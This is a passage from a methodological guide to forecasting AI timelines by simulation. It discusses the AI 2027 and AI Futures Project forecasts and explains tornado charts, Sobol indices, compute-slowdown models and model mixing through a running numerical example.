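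Respondents could also tick "never", and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of both averages. This makes little difference for the 50% chance, where 4% ticked "never". For the 90% chance 16.5% did, which is close to the running example with 15% of its draws missing. The published median for the 90% chance is 2075, but counting "never" as later than any year would move it to about the 60th percentile of the dated answers, which must be 2075 or later. The summary's claim of a nine in ten chance by 2075 therefore leaves out the respondents who thought the chance would never get that high.

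A spread of answers from different people differs from one forecaster's uncertainty. The 2040 figure is the middle respondent's even-odds date, which is a useful summary of opinion. But the gap between 2040 and 2081 mostly reflects a minority who expected a very long wait.

### From the model's output to the forecaster's view

A forecaster who believes the model leaves something out will want to adjust the result. In December 2025, Eli Lifland moved the median for the Automated Coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly to account for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Lifland had similarly moved the *AI 2027* model's date for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030. By the end of 2025, Lifland thought 2030 looked more accurate. Lifland made a smaller allowance for mistakes in the new model because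 the group had tested it better.

Daniel Kokotajlo used the same model with different inputs and kept its median, but widened the distribution at both ends. The wider distribution gave a 9% chance of dramatic developments by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything) would still not exist in 2050. Kokotajlo's intuition favoured earlier dates, but he decided that his intuition was probably wrong.

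A forecaster's final view can be later or earlier than the model's. In January 2026, Lifland's median was about a year and a half later than the model's for the Automated Coder, but a year and a half earlier for TED-AI, the group's term for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model omits the automation of chip research and of the wider economy, both of which should speed up the later stages.

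Adjustments to a model's output can also change the spread while barely changing the median. Davidson gave more weight to both a sudden jump in capability and practical delays. The median takeoff time rose only from 2.9 to 3 years, but the 10th percentile fell from 0.8 to 0.3 years and the 90th rose from 12.5 to 20. A reader who compared only the medians would miss the adjustment.

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update contains a simpler example. With Brendan Halstead's inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Assuming a 15% chance that the model is badly wrong and no Automated Coder arrives before 2035 would give almost the same result, about 60% and 76%. An adjustment stated this way is easier to criticise, because readers can ask whether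 15% is a reasonable allowance for error.

Halstead adjusted the later stages more mechanically. The automation of chip research should prevent a very slow climb from the Automated Coder to TED-AI, so Halstead capped the length of that climb in each simulation, choosing the cap at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. In a quarter of the simulations, Halstead also set a minimum of six months to allow for steps that nobody can hurry. Halstead then reweighted the simulations to match the adjusted dates for the Automated Coder. Other people can reproduce this procedure and dispute each number in it. It also keeps the link between early and late milestones, which a forecaster can easily break by adjusting each median by hand.

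If forecasters always adjust the model's output until it matches what they already believed, the model contributes very little. Publishing the unadjusted output beside the final forecast lets readers see how much of the forecast comes from the model and how much from the forecasters' judgment.

### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027. Many readers took that year for its central forecast. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later.

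Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the group began writing and 2028 by publication in April 2025, when Lifland's was 2031. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that moving the scenario's events by a year or two would have taken a lot of work, and that everyone on the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, or close to it.

The confusion grew when the group released its new model. According to the AI Futures Project, articles in *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and other newspapers compared the old modal year with the new model's run with median inputs. They also treated that run as Kokotajlo's prediction, although the website used Lifland's inputs by default.

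Comparing medians with medians gives a smaller change. If "2028" means the middle of that year, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, to December 2030. Measured from the middle of 2027, the change looks like three and a half years. (By April 2026 Kokotajlo's dates were moving earlier again.) In the running example, a forecaster who publishes the mode one year and the median the next moves the date from May 2030 to the start of 2032 without changing their mind.

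The group acknowledged that it was partly responsible, because it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Other articles implied that the group had been confident about 2027, which no summary statistic would justify.

### Forecasts with a condition attached

Many forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Davidson's final view, for example, allows for ordinary testing and gradual release but not for an unusually large effort to delay deployment because of catastrophic risk. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption".

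Forecasters do not always settle this in advance. The AI Futures Project admitted in August 2026 that its documentation had implied its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, while some of its forecasters had assumed there would be none. Its dates have explicitly assumed no slowdown only since then. Its older and newer forecasts may therefore differ partly because they rest on different assumptions about slowdowns.

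In their latest forecast, the November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". That condition matters because they also called for an industry-wide pause, and the forecast describes what they expect if nobody acts on that advice. Their 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 is a range of probabilities, presumably from the different forecasters, not an interval of dates.

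To get an unconditional forecast, the reader has to add a view about the slowdown. Suppose the running example assumes no slowdown, and the reader thinks there is a 30% chance of one that would add five years to any wait. The chance of arrival within three years then falls from 21% to 0.7 × 21%, or about 15%, and the median wait rises from 5 years to 6.8.

This calculation treats a slowdown as equally likely however fast AI is progressing, but governments and companies may be more likely to intervene when powerful AI looks close. If the chance of a slowdown were 60% in the cases where AI would otherwise arrive within three years, the chance of it arriving that soon would be 0.4 × 21%, or about 8%. Rapid progress could also make competitors less willing to wait, which would raise that chance again. Forecasters who feel unable to judge this are right to publish the conditional forecast, provided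 they repeat the condition wherever they quote the date.

### What a report should state

EPA's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997), from the US Environmental Protection Agency, accompanies a policy that asks for clarity, consistency, transparency, reproducibility and sound methods in risk assessments of this kind. For a forecast of training runs, a report that meets those standards would state:

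- the exact event, including whether the date refers to the start of the run, its end or the public announcement
- the day the forecaster made the forecast, and any condition such as "no deliberate slowdown"
- the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of all draws, including those without a date
- the chance of arrival by two or three dates that matter for decisions
- the cut-off year, the share of draws without a date, and how any published mean treats them
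- the median-input run, if it appears at all, under its own label
- the model's output and the forecaster's final view side by side, with the reasons for any difference and the name of the person whose inputs and judgment they reflect
- the number of draws, the code and the random seed

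## Building and reading a tornado chart

In the running example, the 80% interval runs from 2.2 to 11.2 years. A tornado chart gives a first indication of which inputs make it so wide. Each input has a horizontal bar spanning the model's results as that input goes from low to high while the others stay fixed. The bars are sorted with the longest at the top, so the chart looks like a tornado. Forecasters use it mainly to decide which inputs deserve more research. Schuyler (1994), in *Decision analysis in projects*, a tutorial for project managers, estimates that two to five inputs typically cause 95% of the uncertainty.

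### The procedure

1. Choose one result to explain, such as the number of years until the training run.
2. Set every input to its median, run the model once and mark the result with a vertical line.
3. Move one input to its 10th percentile, leave the others alone and record the result.
4. Move the same input to its 90th percentile and record the result.
5. Return that input to its median, then repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next input.
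6. Draw a bar between the two results for each input, and sort the bars from longest to shortest.

A tornado chart needs no random draws. With ten inputs, it takes 21 runs: one with every input at its central value, plus a low and a high run for each input. The program described in GoldSim's *Sensitivity Analysis* makes 30 because it repeats the central run for every input.

For the running example, in which the wait is D / g, the vertical line is at 5 years.

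| Input | Wait at its 10th percentile | Wait at its 90th percentile | Length of bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, factors of ten still to climb | 1.5 / 0.6 = 2.5 years | 6 / 0.6 = 10 years | 7.5 years |
| g, factors of ten gained per year | 3 / 0.4 = 7.5 years | 3 / 0.9 = 3.3 years | 4.2 years |

A low value of g gives a long wait, so the low end of its bar is on the right. Colouring the two halves of each bar differently, as GoldSim does, lets readers see which way each input moves the date.

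Running the model only at the low and high ends of an input's range can miss effects in between. For example, a model might include the share of a company's chips that goes to experiments. If the share is too small, algorithms improve slowly, and if it is too large, few chips remain for the training run. Both ends of the range could then give the same late date, and the bar would have no length. Extending every bar to include the central result fixes this case, and a few more runs inside the range would catch most others.

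If an input's pessimistic value gives no date before the cut-off year, its bar should run to the edge of the chart and end in an arrow.

### Why the bars don't add up

Setting every input in the chart to its bad end, and then every input to its good end, gives a range wider than the forecast's 80% interval, because two extreme values seldom coincide. In the running example, the results are 6 / 0.4 = 15 years and 1.5 / 0.9 = 1.7 years, a range of 13.3 years. About 92% of draws fall within that range, and the true 80% interval is 9 years wide.

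Adding the lengths of the bars gives 11.7 years, which is also too much. The correct way to combine them here uses logarithms and squares. D can double or halve the wait, and g can change it by a factor of 1.5. The natural logarithms of these factors are 0.693 and 0.405, and

√(0.693² + 0.405²) = 0.803

Since e^0.803 is 2.23, the interval runs from 5 / 2.23 to 5 × 2.23, or 2.2 to 11.2 years. This calculation is exact only for independent lognormal inputs that the formula multiplies or divides, but it shows why short bars add little to the total interval. If the forecaster learned g exactly, the second bar would disappear, but the interval would only shrink to D's bar, from 2.5 to 10 years.

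### What makes a bar long

A bar's length depends on how strongly the model responds to the input and on how wide the input's range is. Schuyler compares this to leverage, in which force and distance multiply. In the running example, each extra factor of ten in D adds 1.67 years, and D's range is 4.5 factors of ten wide, so its bar is 7.5 years long.

If D's range were as narrow as g's, a factor of 1.5 either way, its bar would run from 3.3 to 7.5 years, the same as g's. D is at the top only because the forecaster is less sure of it. This can mislead, because overconfidence about an input shortens its bar and moves it down the chart, where people are less likely to question it.

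Changing every input by the same percentage ignores the differences between their ranges. Changing D by 10% either way gives a wait of 4.5 to 5.5 years, and the same change in g gives 4.5 to 5.6 years, so the two inputs look almost equally important. A spider diagram, which plots the result against the percentage change in each input, has the same limitation. *Identifying Factors for the Sensitivity Analysis*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's guide to estimating costs, says that varying inputs by arbitrary plus-or-minus percentages is not a valid sensitivity analysis.

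Changing every input by the same percentage shows how steeply the formula responds to each one. But a forecaster usually wants to know where the uncertainty comes from, and a 10% error may be tiny for one input and impossible for another. The result also depends on the units. In the running example, raising the target by 10% in FLOP adds 25 days to the wait, while raising D by 10% doubles the target and adds half a year.

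### Why the bars are lopsided

D's bar extends 2.5 years to the left of the vertical line and 5 years to the right. The wait is proportional to D, so the bar is lopsided in the same way as D's range, which runs from 1.5 to 6 around a median of 3.

The range for g extends further above the median (0.3) than below it (0.2), but its bar extends further to the right, toward longer timelines (2.5 years), than to the left (1.7 years). This happens because the model divides by g, so a decrease in growth lengthens the timeline by more than an equal increase shortens it.

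On a logarithmic time axis, both bars would be symmetrical. An ordinary axis is easier for most readers, but a long right-hand side doesn't mean that late dates are more likely, because each input is still equally likely to fall above or below its median.

### Inputs with no bar

A tornado chart has no bar for an input with a single fixed value, however much the result depends on it. For example, the original *AI 2027* model fixed the shrink fraction in its accelerating curve, so a chart of that curve would have had no bar for it. The AI Futures Project's later model gives the corresponding input a range, and METR reports that this input can move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, which would make a bar 21 years long.

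METR's sensitivity chart likewise omits the growth of computing power and the starting rate of software progress, which its model fixes. With a short list of the fixed inputs beside the chart, readers could see what it leaves out. The forecaster should also try a plausible low and high value for each fixed input, even if the main simulation keeps it fixed.

Percentiles can hide rare possibilities in the same way. If there is an 8% chance that the capability is out of reach, both the 10th and 90th percentiles of that input are "reachable", so its bar has no length. Inputs with only a few possible values, such as a choice between two growth curves, need one run per value, with the probabilities written next to the bar.

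### Other charts with the same shape

Some software draws sorted bars that represent correlations instead of dates. The method Schuyler describes is to run the full simulation, save the inputs for each draw, and calculate the rank correlation between each input and the result. A rank correlation is 1 if sorting the draws by the input puts them in the same order as sorting them by the result. In the running example, it is about 0.85 for D and −0.49 for g, which puts the inputs in the same order as the classic chart. But the bars have no units of time, so they don't show how many years each input shifts the result.

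Correlation bars can also overstate an input's effect. In Schuyler's example, shipping cost has little effect of its own but is strongly linked to the amount of material, so it would still have a noticeable bar. The tutorial suggests temporarily switching off the link. The classic chart avoids this problem because it varies shipping cost alone.

For a third kind of chart, the modeller holds one input at a low or high value, draws all the others at random, and plots the median result. METR uses a version that plots the median year of 99% automation of AI research across the whole range of each parameter. The parameters that delay that year the most are how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how much more efficient AI must become to automate more of the work. The division of research progress between labour and computing power has little effect, because both grow fast in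 the model.

This method gives the same bars as the classic chart for the running example, but it can give different ones in other models. One such model is the earlier one of a capability with three independent requirements, each with the running example's distribution of waits. If the first requirement takes only 2.2 years, the classic chart gives a result of 5 years, because it sets the other two to their medians. Drawing the other two at random gives a median of 7 years. The 7-year figure is a better guide to how learning about that requirement would change the forecast.

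Another advantage of holding one input fixed and drawing the others is that the result can be a probability, such as the chance of arrival within three years. In the running example, this chance is 21%. A single classic run gives only one date, so it can't give that chance.

| Input held fixed | Chance within 3 years at its 10th percentile | Chance within 3 years at its 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
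| D | 72% | Under 0.1% |
| g | 5% | 42% |

A company that needs three years to prepare its protections would learn more from this table than from the bars measured in years. The chart's title should include the method used to produce it, since charts made with different methods can look identical.

### Davidson's parameter importance analysis

Davidson ranked the inputs to the 2023 takeoff model by moving each one from a "conservative" to an "aggressive" value with the others fixed. The result to explain was the length of takeoff, from 20% to full automation of cognitive tasks. The most important inputs, in order, were:

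1. the training compute needed for AGI
2. the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AGI
3. how much faster research goes when the research effort doubles
4. how much additional research improves algorithms
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy
6. how far the tasks that AI cannot yet do hold up research
7. how far letting an AI think for longer can replace a larger training run

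This ranking does not apply to arrival dates. "Aggressive" values here are those that make takeoff faster, and some of them, such as a narrow gap, delay AGI. If the compute needed for AGI stays the same, narrowing the gap makes useful but less capable AI arrive later, which leaves it less time to speed up research. Takeoff is then shorter but ends later, so this input's bar would point the other way in a chart of arrival dates.

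For most inputs, the bars also cover the full range instead of the middle 80% used in the procedure above, because the simulation never draws a value beyond the conservative or aggressive one.

Moving one input at a time ignores the correlations between inputs, which matter a good deal in this model. If AGI needs less compute, the gap is probably smaller too, which shortens takeoff. Developers would also reach the start of takeoff while their largest training runs still used a small share of the world's chips, so they could cross the gap quickly by raising that share. The first bar holds the gap fixed, so it includes only this second effect.

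Some combinations of inputs are impossible, and Davidson's Monte Carlo simulation redraws them. For example, if AGI needed 10²⁸ FLOP and the gap were four orders of magnitude, AI able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks would have needed only 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest training run at the time was about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so that AI should already have existed. Anyone building a tornado chart has to check for such combinations too.

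In the running example, the classic bar for D runs from 2.5 to 10 years whatever the correlation between D and g. If the correlation between their logarithms is −0.5, a D of 6 typically comes with a g of 0.49 instead of 0.6, and a D of 1.5 with a g of 0.73. Moving g along with D then gives a wider bar, from 2.0 to 12.2 years. With a correlation of +0.5, the bar is narrower, from 3.1 to 8.2 years.

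Davidson's list includes no growth rates for investment, although the simulation strongly links investment in software research, hardware research and training. Each rate may have a modest effect alone while the group has a large one. A separate bar for all the rates moving together would show whether this is the case.

Epoch AI, which programmed the model, calls this analysis "superficial" in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* and considers the Monte Carlo results especially important. The ranking is still a sensible guide to which inputs to examine first, but the difference between, say, fourth and fifth place probably means little.

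### A test case from AI video

*Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) allows a direct comparison between a tornado chart and a full simulation. It estimates the yearly electricity use, emissions and hardware needs of text-to-video services worldwide, including the training of their models. The method is the same as for a timeline forecast, although the outputs are not dates. When all inputs varied together in 10,000 draws, the median electricity use for 2026 was 724 gigawatt-hours, with a 90% interval of 477 to 1,161.

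Each bar in the tornado charts comes from drawing 10,000 values of one input while holding the others at their medians. The bar spans the 5th to 95th percentiles of the results. Because electricity use rises or falls steadily with each input, two runs at the input's own 5th and 95th percentiles would give practically the same bar.

There are five panels, one for each output, and the longest bar in every panel has the same printed length. Readers can therefore compare bars within a panel but not between panels. The supplement gives the actual lengths, including these:

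| Input | Electricity (GWh) | Greenhouse-gas emissions (thousand tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon intensity of the grid | 0 | 340.9 |
| Data-centre energy overhead | 417.3 | 64.2 |
| Energy per training run | 382.5 | 66.3 |
| Development work per training run | 223.0 | 38.6 |
| Number of videos | 160.1 | 27.4 |
| Training runs per year | 146.7 | 25.4 |
| GPU lifespan | 0 | 12.2 |
| GPU utilisation | 16.8 | 4.8 |
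| Sum of the bars | 1,346 | 580 |
| Width of the 90% interval from joint draws | 684 | 386 |

The widths of the electricity bars add up to nearly twice the width of the real interval, which is 684 GWh. Squaring the widths, adding them and taking the square root gives 646 GWh, which is much closer. The same calculation for emissions gives 357 thousand tonnes, against a real width of 386 thousand.

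The input that ranks first in a tornado chart depends on the output. Data-centre overhead ranks first for electricity use, energy per training run ranks first for water use and the number of GPUs, and GPU lifespan ranks first for raw-material depletion. The grid's carbon intensity has the largest effect on emissions but none on electricity use. A chart for one output is therefore a poor guide to another, and a chart of takeoff length is likewise a poor guide to arrival dates.

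The number of videos has only the fourth-longest bar for electricity, although the supplement calls it the model's "dominant input". Generating videos uses about two-thirds of the electricity and training about one-third, so 10% more videos adds roughly twice as much electricity as 10% more energy per training run. But the number of videos ranges only from 6.2 to 9.5 billion, while the energy per training run ranges from 130 to 1,800 megawatt-hours. Training has the longer bar mainly because companies disclose so little about it.

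The chart omits other important uncertainties because the model fixes their values. The model multiplies the energy of generating a video by 0.279 to represent how much companies have optimised their software. Coignion and colleagues took this factor from one commercial video model, Seedance 1.5, although the factors for the seven video models in the same survey range from 0.084 to 1.307. Varying the factor only from 0.084 to 0.279, the range for Google's Veo and ByteDance's Seedance models, would change electricity use by about 340 GWh and produce the third-longest bar. The model also fixes the mix of video lengths and resolutions, which comes from a single service, OpenAI's Sora.

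The study warns that the ranking "can be an artefact of the design", because changing one input at a time hides how inputs compound. Its formulas show that this could change which input ranks first for electricity. The model multiplies the energy of a training run by the number of runs and by an allowance for preliminary and failed runs. The chart holds this allowance at its median, about 3.1 times the energy of the final run. If the chart held it at 4 instead, well within its range of 0.5 to 6, the bar for energy per training run would grow to about 463 GWh and overtake the bar for data-centre overhead, which would grow to about 448 GWh.

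This problem is less likely to affect the top bar for emissions, because it is five times as long as the next one. Its weakness is the range of carbon intensities, which comes from European electricity grids and isn't weighted by where companies generate the videos. If most of the videos turned out to be generated on one or two known grids, the bar would be much shorter.

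## Measuring sensitivity when inputs interact or the model itself is in doubt

How far one input moves the date can depend on the others. In the running example, raising D from 3 to 6 adds 7.5 years to the wait if g is 0.4, 5 years if g is 0.6 and 3.3 years if g is 0.9. A tornado chart holds g at 0.6 while varying D, so it shows only the 5-year effect. To calculate Sobol indices, we vary all the inputs at once and divide the variance of the result among them.

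### First-order and total indices

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. In the running example it is 17.8 square years, which gives a standard deviation of 4.2 years. An input's first-order Sobol index is the share of this variance that the forecaster would remove, on average, by learning only that input's exact value.

Most models need extra simulation to estimate it, but the running example has an exact answer. For each input, take the σ of its logarithm and calculate e^(σ²) − 1, which is 0.340 for D and 0.105 for g. The variance of the wait, divided by the square of its mean, is then

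1.340 × 1.105 − 1 = 0.340 + 0.105 + 0.036 = 0.481

D alone contributes 0.340 and g alone contributes 0.105. The remaining 0.036 comes from their interaction, because the effect of each input depends on the other. Dividing each by the total of 0.481 gives 71% for D, 22% for g and 7% for the interaction.

An input's total index includes the effect of every interaction involving it, so it is 78% for D and 29% for g. The total index is also the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the forecaster learned the value of every other input. The two total indices sum to more than 100% because both include the interaction between D and g.

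The first-order index is better for choosing what to research next, and the total index for deciding what can safely be left out. If an input's total index is close to zero, fixing it at one value hardly changes the spread. Fixing an input whose first-order index is zero can still change the spread a lot, because the input may interact with others. Suppose chipmakers choose one of two designs and researchers independently choose one of two kinds of algorithm. If the choices suit each other, the training run happens three years early, and if they don't, it happens three years late. When all four combinations are equally likely, learning only the chip design or only the algorithm leaves early and late equally likely, so each input has a first-order index of zero and a total index of 100%.

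### One model, three sets of indices

The indices also depend on which result the forecaster asks about.

| Result | D alone | g alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in years | 71% | 22% | 7% |
| Logarithm of the wait | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Whether the wait is under 3 years | 50% | 14% | 36% |

The interaction disappears on a log scale because ln(wait) = ln(D) − ln(g), so doubling D adds the same amount to ln(wait) whatever g is. The split in years gives more weight to the few draws with very long waits, which combine a high D with a low g.

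For a yes-or-no result with probability p, the variance is p × (1 − p). Here the interaction is large. If D is 6, hardly any plausible growth rate reaches the target within three years, so learning g tells us almost nothing more. If D is 1.5, the answer depends on whether g is above 0.5. A company that needs three years to prepare would therefore gain much more from studying both inputs than the two separate indices suggest.

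Yes-or-no results are also the practical choice when some draws never reach the target. The variance of the date is then undefined, but every draw can still be classified by whether it reaches the target within three years.

### Estimating the indices

For other models, the usual method is to rerun the simulation with some inputs swapped:

1. Make two independent sets of draws, A and B, and run the model on both.
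2. Take set A, replace only its values of D with those from set B, and run the model again.
3. Compare these mixed results with the results from B. The two share nothing except D, so the correlation between them estimates D's first-order index.
4. Compare the mixed results with the results from A, which differ only in D. Half the average squared difference, divided by the variance, estimates D's total index.
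5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every other input.

With ten inputs and sets of 10,000 draws, this takes 120,000 runs of the model. A tornado chart takes 21.

Rank correlations take less computation because they need only the draws the forecaster already has. Squaring the running example's correlations of 0.85 for D and −0.49 for g gives 0.73 and 0.24, close to the 75% and 25% split on the log scale. The shortcut works here because the wait always rises with D and falls with g. It can fail badly for an input whose best value is in the middle of its range, and in the chip-design example it would give zero for both inputs. A forecaster with a fast model should calculate the Sobol indices, and one with a slow model can start with rank correlations and a few scatter plots.

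### What linked inputs do to the indices

All these measures become harder to interpret when the inputs are linked. The table uses the logarithm of the wait, so the formula itself creates no interaction.

| Correlation between ln(D) and ln(g) | First-order index, D and g | Total index, D and g | Rank correlation, D and g |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 66% and 1% | 99% and 34% | 0.80 and −0.09 |
| 0 | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.85 and −0.49 |
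| −0.5 | 87% and 61% | 39% and 13% | 0.92 and −0.77 |

Because the correlation is negative, a forecaster who learns that D is high also learns that g is probably low. Each first-order index therefore includes some of the other input's effect, and the two sum to 148%. The total indices shrink for the same reason.

The positive correlation is more misleading. Fast growth shortens the wait, but it also suggests that D is larger, and in this example the two effects almost cancel. Learning g alone removes only 1% of the variance, and its rank correlation with the wait is close to zero. Yet once D is known, all the remaining uncertainty is about g, so it would be a mistake to conclude from these figures that growth is irrelevant.

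When inputs are linked, a first-order index still correctly measures the benefit of learning one input's value, but the indices no longer divide the variance into separate parts. The simplest remedy is to treat linked inputs as a group and calculate one index for learning all of them together.

### A worked case: can AI research keep accelerating?

Tadepalli used Sobol indices to find which inputs determine whether AI research can keep accelerating with fixed chips and staff. In that model, this requires fast enough progress in both efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on tasks that AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Both have to improve because the tasks that still need people would otherwise limit the overall pace, and because the same chips have to cover more tasks as capability grows.

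Both of these ratios must exceed 1:

efficiency ratio = efficiency growth / staff growth

capability ratio = (task-length index × software share × horizon growth) / ((1 − substitution) × staff growth)

The task-length index measures how quickly work becomes scarcer as tasks get longer. At its baseline value, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The table gives growth rates as natural logarithms per year, so 0.92 means growth by a factor of e^0.92, or about 2.5, per year.

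| Input | Baseline | Range | First-order index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | 0.45 |
| Staff growth | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | 0.11 |
| Task-length index | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | 0.02 |
| Substitution between tasks | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Software's share of horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Time-horizon growth | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | 0.00 |

With every input at its baseline, the efficiency ratio is 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07 and the capability ratio is 3.45. Both conditions hold, but the first holds only narrowly.

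In 200,000 draws, the efficiency ratio exceeded 1 in 56%, the capability ratio in 85%, and both in 49%. If the two were independent, both would exceed 1 in about 48% of draws (0.56 × 0.85). The slight excess comes from the staff growth that the two ratios share.

The lower of the two ratios decides the outcome. It is 1.07 at baseline, but its median across the draws is 0.99, below the threshold. The efficiency ratio still has a median of 1.07, but the capability ratio is the lower one in 20% of draws, which can only lower the result. The median capability ratio is 2.01, well below the baseline of 3.45, mainly because the ranges for substitution and the task-length index put most draws below their baselines. Setting every input to its true median gives a capability ratio of about 1.9, so a reader who took the baseline for a median-input run would overestimate that ratio. Tadepalli attaches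 no importance to the gap between 0.99 and 1.07, given how noisy the data are.

Knowing the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the variance in the outcome, and knowing all five other inputs together would remove 24%. The remaining 31% is interaction between efficiency growth and the other inputs, so the total index of efficiency growth is 76%. The interaction arises because knowing staff growth as well helps only when efficiency grows between 1.9-fold and 3.2-fold a year. Below that range, in about 18% of draws, efficiency grows more slowly than even the lowest staff growth in the model, so the efficiency condition always fails. Above it, in about 29% of draws, the condition always holds.

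The capability inputs have small indices even though their ranges are wide. The 95% interval for the capability ratio runs from 0.60 to 8.22, but most of it is above 1, and an increase from 3 to 6 doesn't change a yes-or-no outcome. The ranking of inputs could be different for a question about how fast research would accelerate.

Tadepalli warns that 49% "is not the probability" of such an acceleration, because the input distributions span only the published evidence. For example, no direct estimate of the substitution input exists, and the efficiency and staff figures cover different periods. The finding that the efficiency ratio is the lower of the two in 80% of draws is more robust, because it doesn't depend on whether either ratio is just above or just below 1.

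### Doubts that no input range covers

Tadepalli's model counts the compute that runs automated researchers but not the compute that researchers use for experiments, which could be one of the biggest obstacles to acceleration. It also leaves out AI that chooses research directions better than any human. Wider ranges for the six inputs would not account for either omission. To measure how either one affects the forecast, someone has to change the formula and run the model again.

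In December 2025, Kokotajlo took the AI Futures Project's model and replaced accelerating growth in the time horizon with exponential growth. With the other inputs unchanged, the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of recent models, about four months, the forecast was 2030. The choice of curve and the choice of data interact, so changing the curve adds five years only at the original doubling time.

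Kokotajlo also doubted whether the other inputs should have stayed fixed. Someone who believes in exponential growth probably interprets long time horizons differently, and so has a different view of the horizon an Automated Coder needs. Changing only the growth curve may therefore produce a set of assumptions that nobody holds.

### What a compute slowdown does

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, changed a different assumption, that whatever has driven the trend in the time horizon will continue. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and better algorithms come from experiments that also need compute. Both the horizon and compute grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, so in the model their growth rates are proportional, and halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the horizon.

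They then used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which the press reported in September 2025. In these projections, compute grows at about the usual rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would then complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the simple trend implies. For 80% reliability on one-month tasks, the delay is seven years.

The running example shows why a slowdown delays harder milestones more. Suppose g halves after two years. Each year of the original wait beyond the second then takes two years. In the median-input run, the first two years cover 1.2 factors of ten and the remaining 1.8 take 6 years, so the wait is 8 years instead of 5. If D is 6, the wait rises from 10 years to 18. Across all draws, the 10th percentile rises only from 2.2 to 2.5 years, while the 90th rises from 11.2 to 20.3.

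As a check, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. On log scales, the time horizon rose with compute roughly in a straight line, as the theory requires, with some levelling off at the top. They don't consider this decisive because it rests on only two families.

They also tried two other versions of the formula, and a forecaster could not have guessed from the formulas alone which would matter more. Adding human researchers made little difference, with halved compute growth cutting horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Allowing for the levelling off had a much larger effect, lengthening the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability from two years to seven.

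This model rules out an acceleration driven by software alone because it assumes that only compute limits algorithmic progress. Tadepalli's model makes the opposite simplification by leaving out experiment compute. Neither could produce the other's results, however wide its input ranges. Reality is probably somewhere between them, and a forecaster who uses only one has chosen between these assumptions before sampling any inputs.

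### Where five years came from

The largest published example of such a change is the replacement of the *AI 2027* timelines model. With median inputs and accelerating growth, the old model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, while its successor gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the difference of about five years as follows:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of inputs, mostly about the time horizon | 1 year |
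| Less help from AI before the milestone | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute as an input to research | 1 year |

The first and third rows are changes to inputs, which wide enough ranges in the old model might have covered. The second and fourth are mostly changes to the model itself. The old model implied that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast. The forecasters hadn't realised they were assuming this, and it ignores how improvements get harder to find. They had also overestimated how much AI would help on the way to the milestone. About half of that overestimate came from a bug, and the rest from their choice of interpolation.

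A breakdown like this usually depends on the order of the changes. For example, if a forecaster raises D from 3 to 4.5 and lowers g from 0.6 to 0.45, the wait doubles from 5 to 10 years. D accounts for 2.5 of the extra years if it changes first, and 3.3 if g changes first. The project's figures are therefore best read as approximate.

The full distributions moved too. The new model gives a 9% chance that a superhuman coder arrives before the old model's median date, compared with 50% under the old model. Very few people would widen an input range enough to cover a change that large, especially for an assumption they don't know they have made.

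### Mixing models

When two formulas are plausible, the forecaster can give each a weight and mix them, as with conflicting sources for one input. For each draw, the computer picks one formula at random according to the weights.

Suppose the original running example has a weight of 70% and the version in which growth halves after two years has 30%.

| | Original | Growth halves | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
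| Chance within 3 years | 21% | 13% | 19% |
| Median wait | 5 years | 8 years | 5.6 years |
| 90th percentile | 11.2 years | 20.3 years | 14.2 years |

The mixture's chance of arrival by any date is the weighted average of the two models' chances. Percentiles don't average in this way. The weighted average of the medians is 5.9 years, but the mixture's median is 5.6. Averaging medians becomes a serious mistake when the models disagree strongly. If nearly all of one model's draws fall around 2028 and nearly all of the other's around 2040, the average of their medians is a date that is unlikely under either model.

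In a mixture, the choice of model is one more uncertain input, so it has a Sobol index, which is about 10% here. The two models' medians are three years apart, but most of the variance is within each model and would remain even if we learned which model is right.

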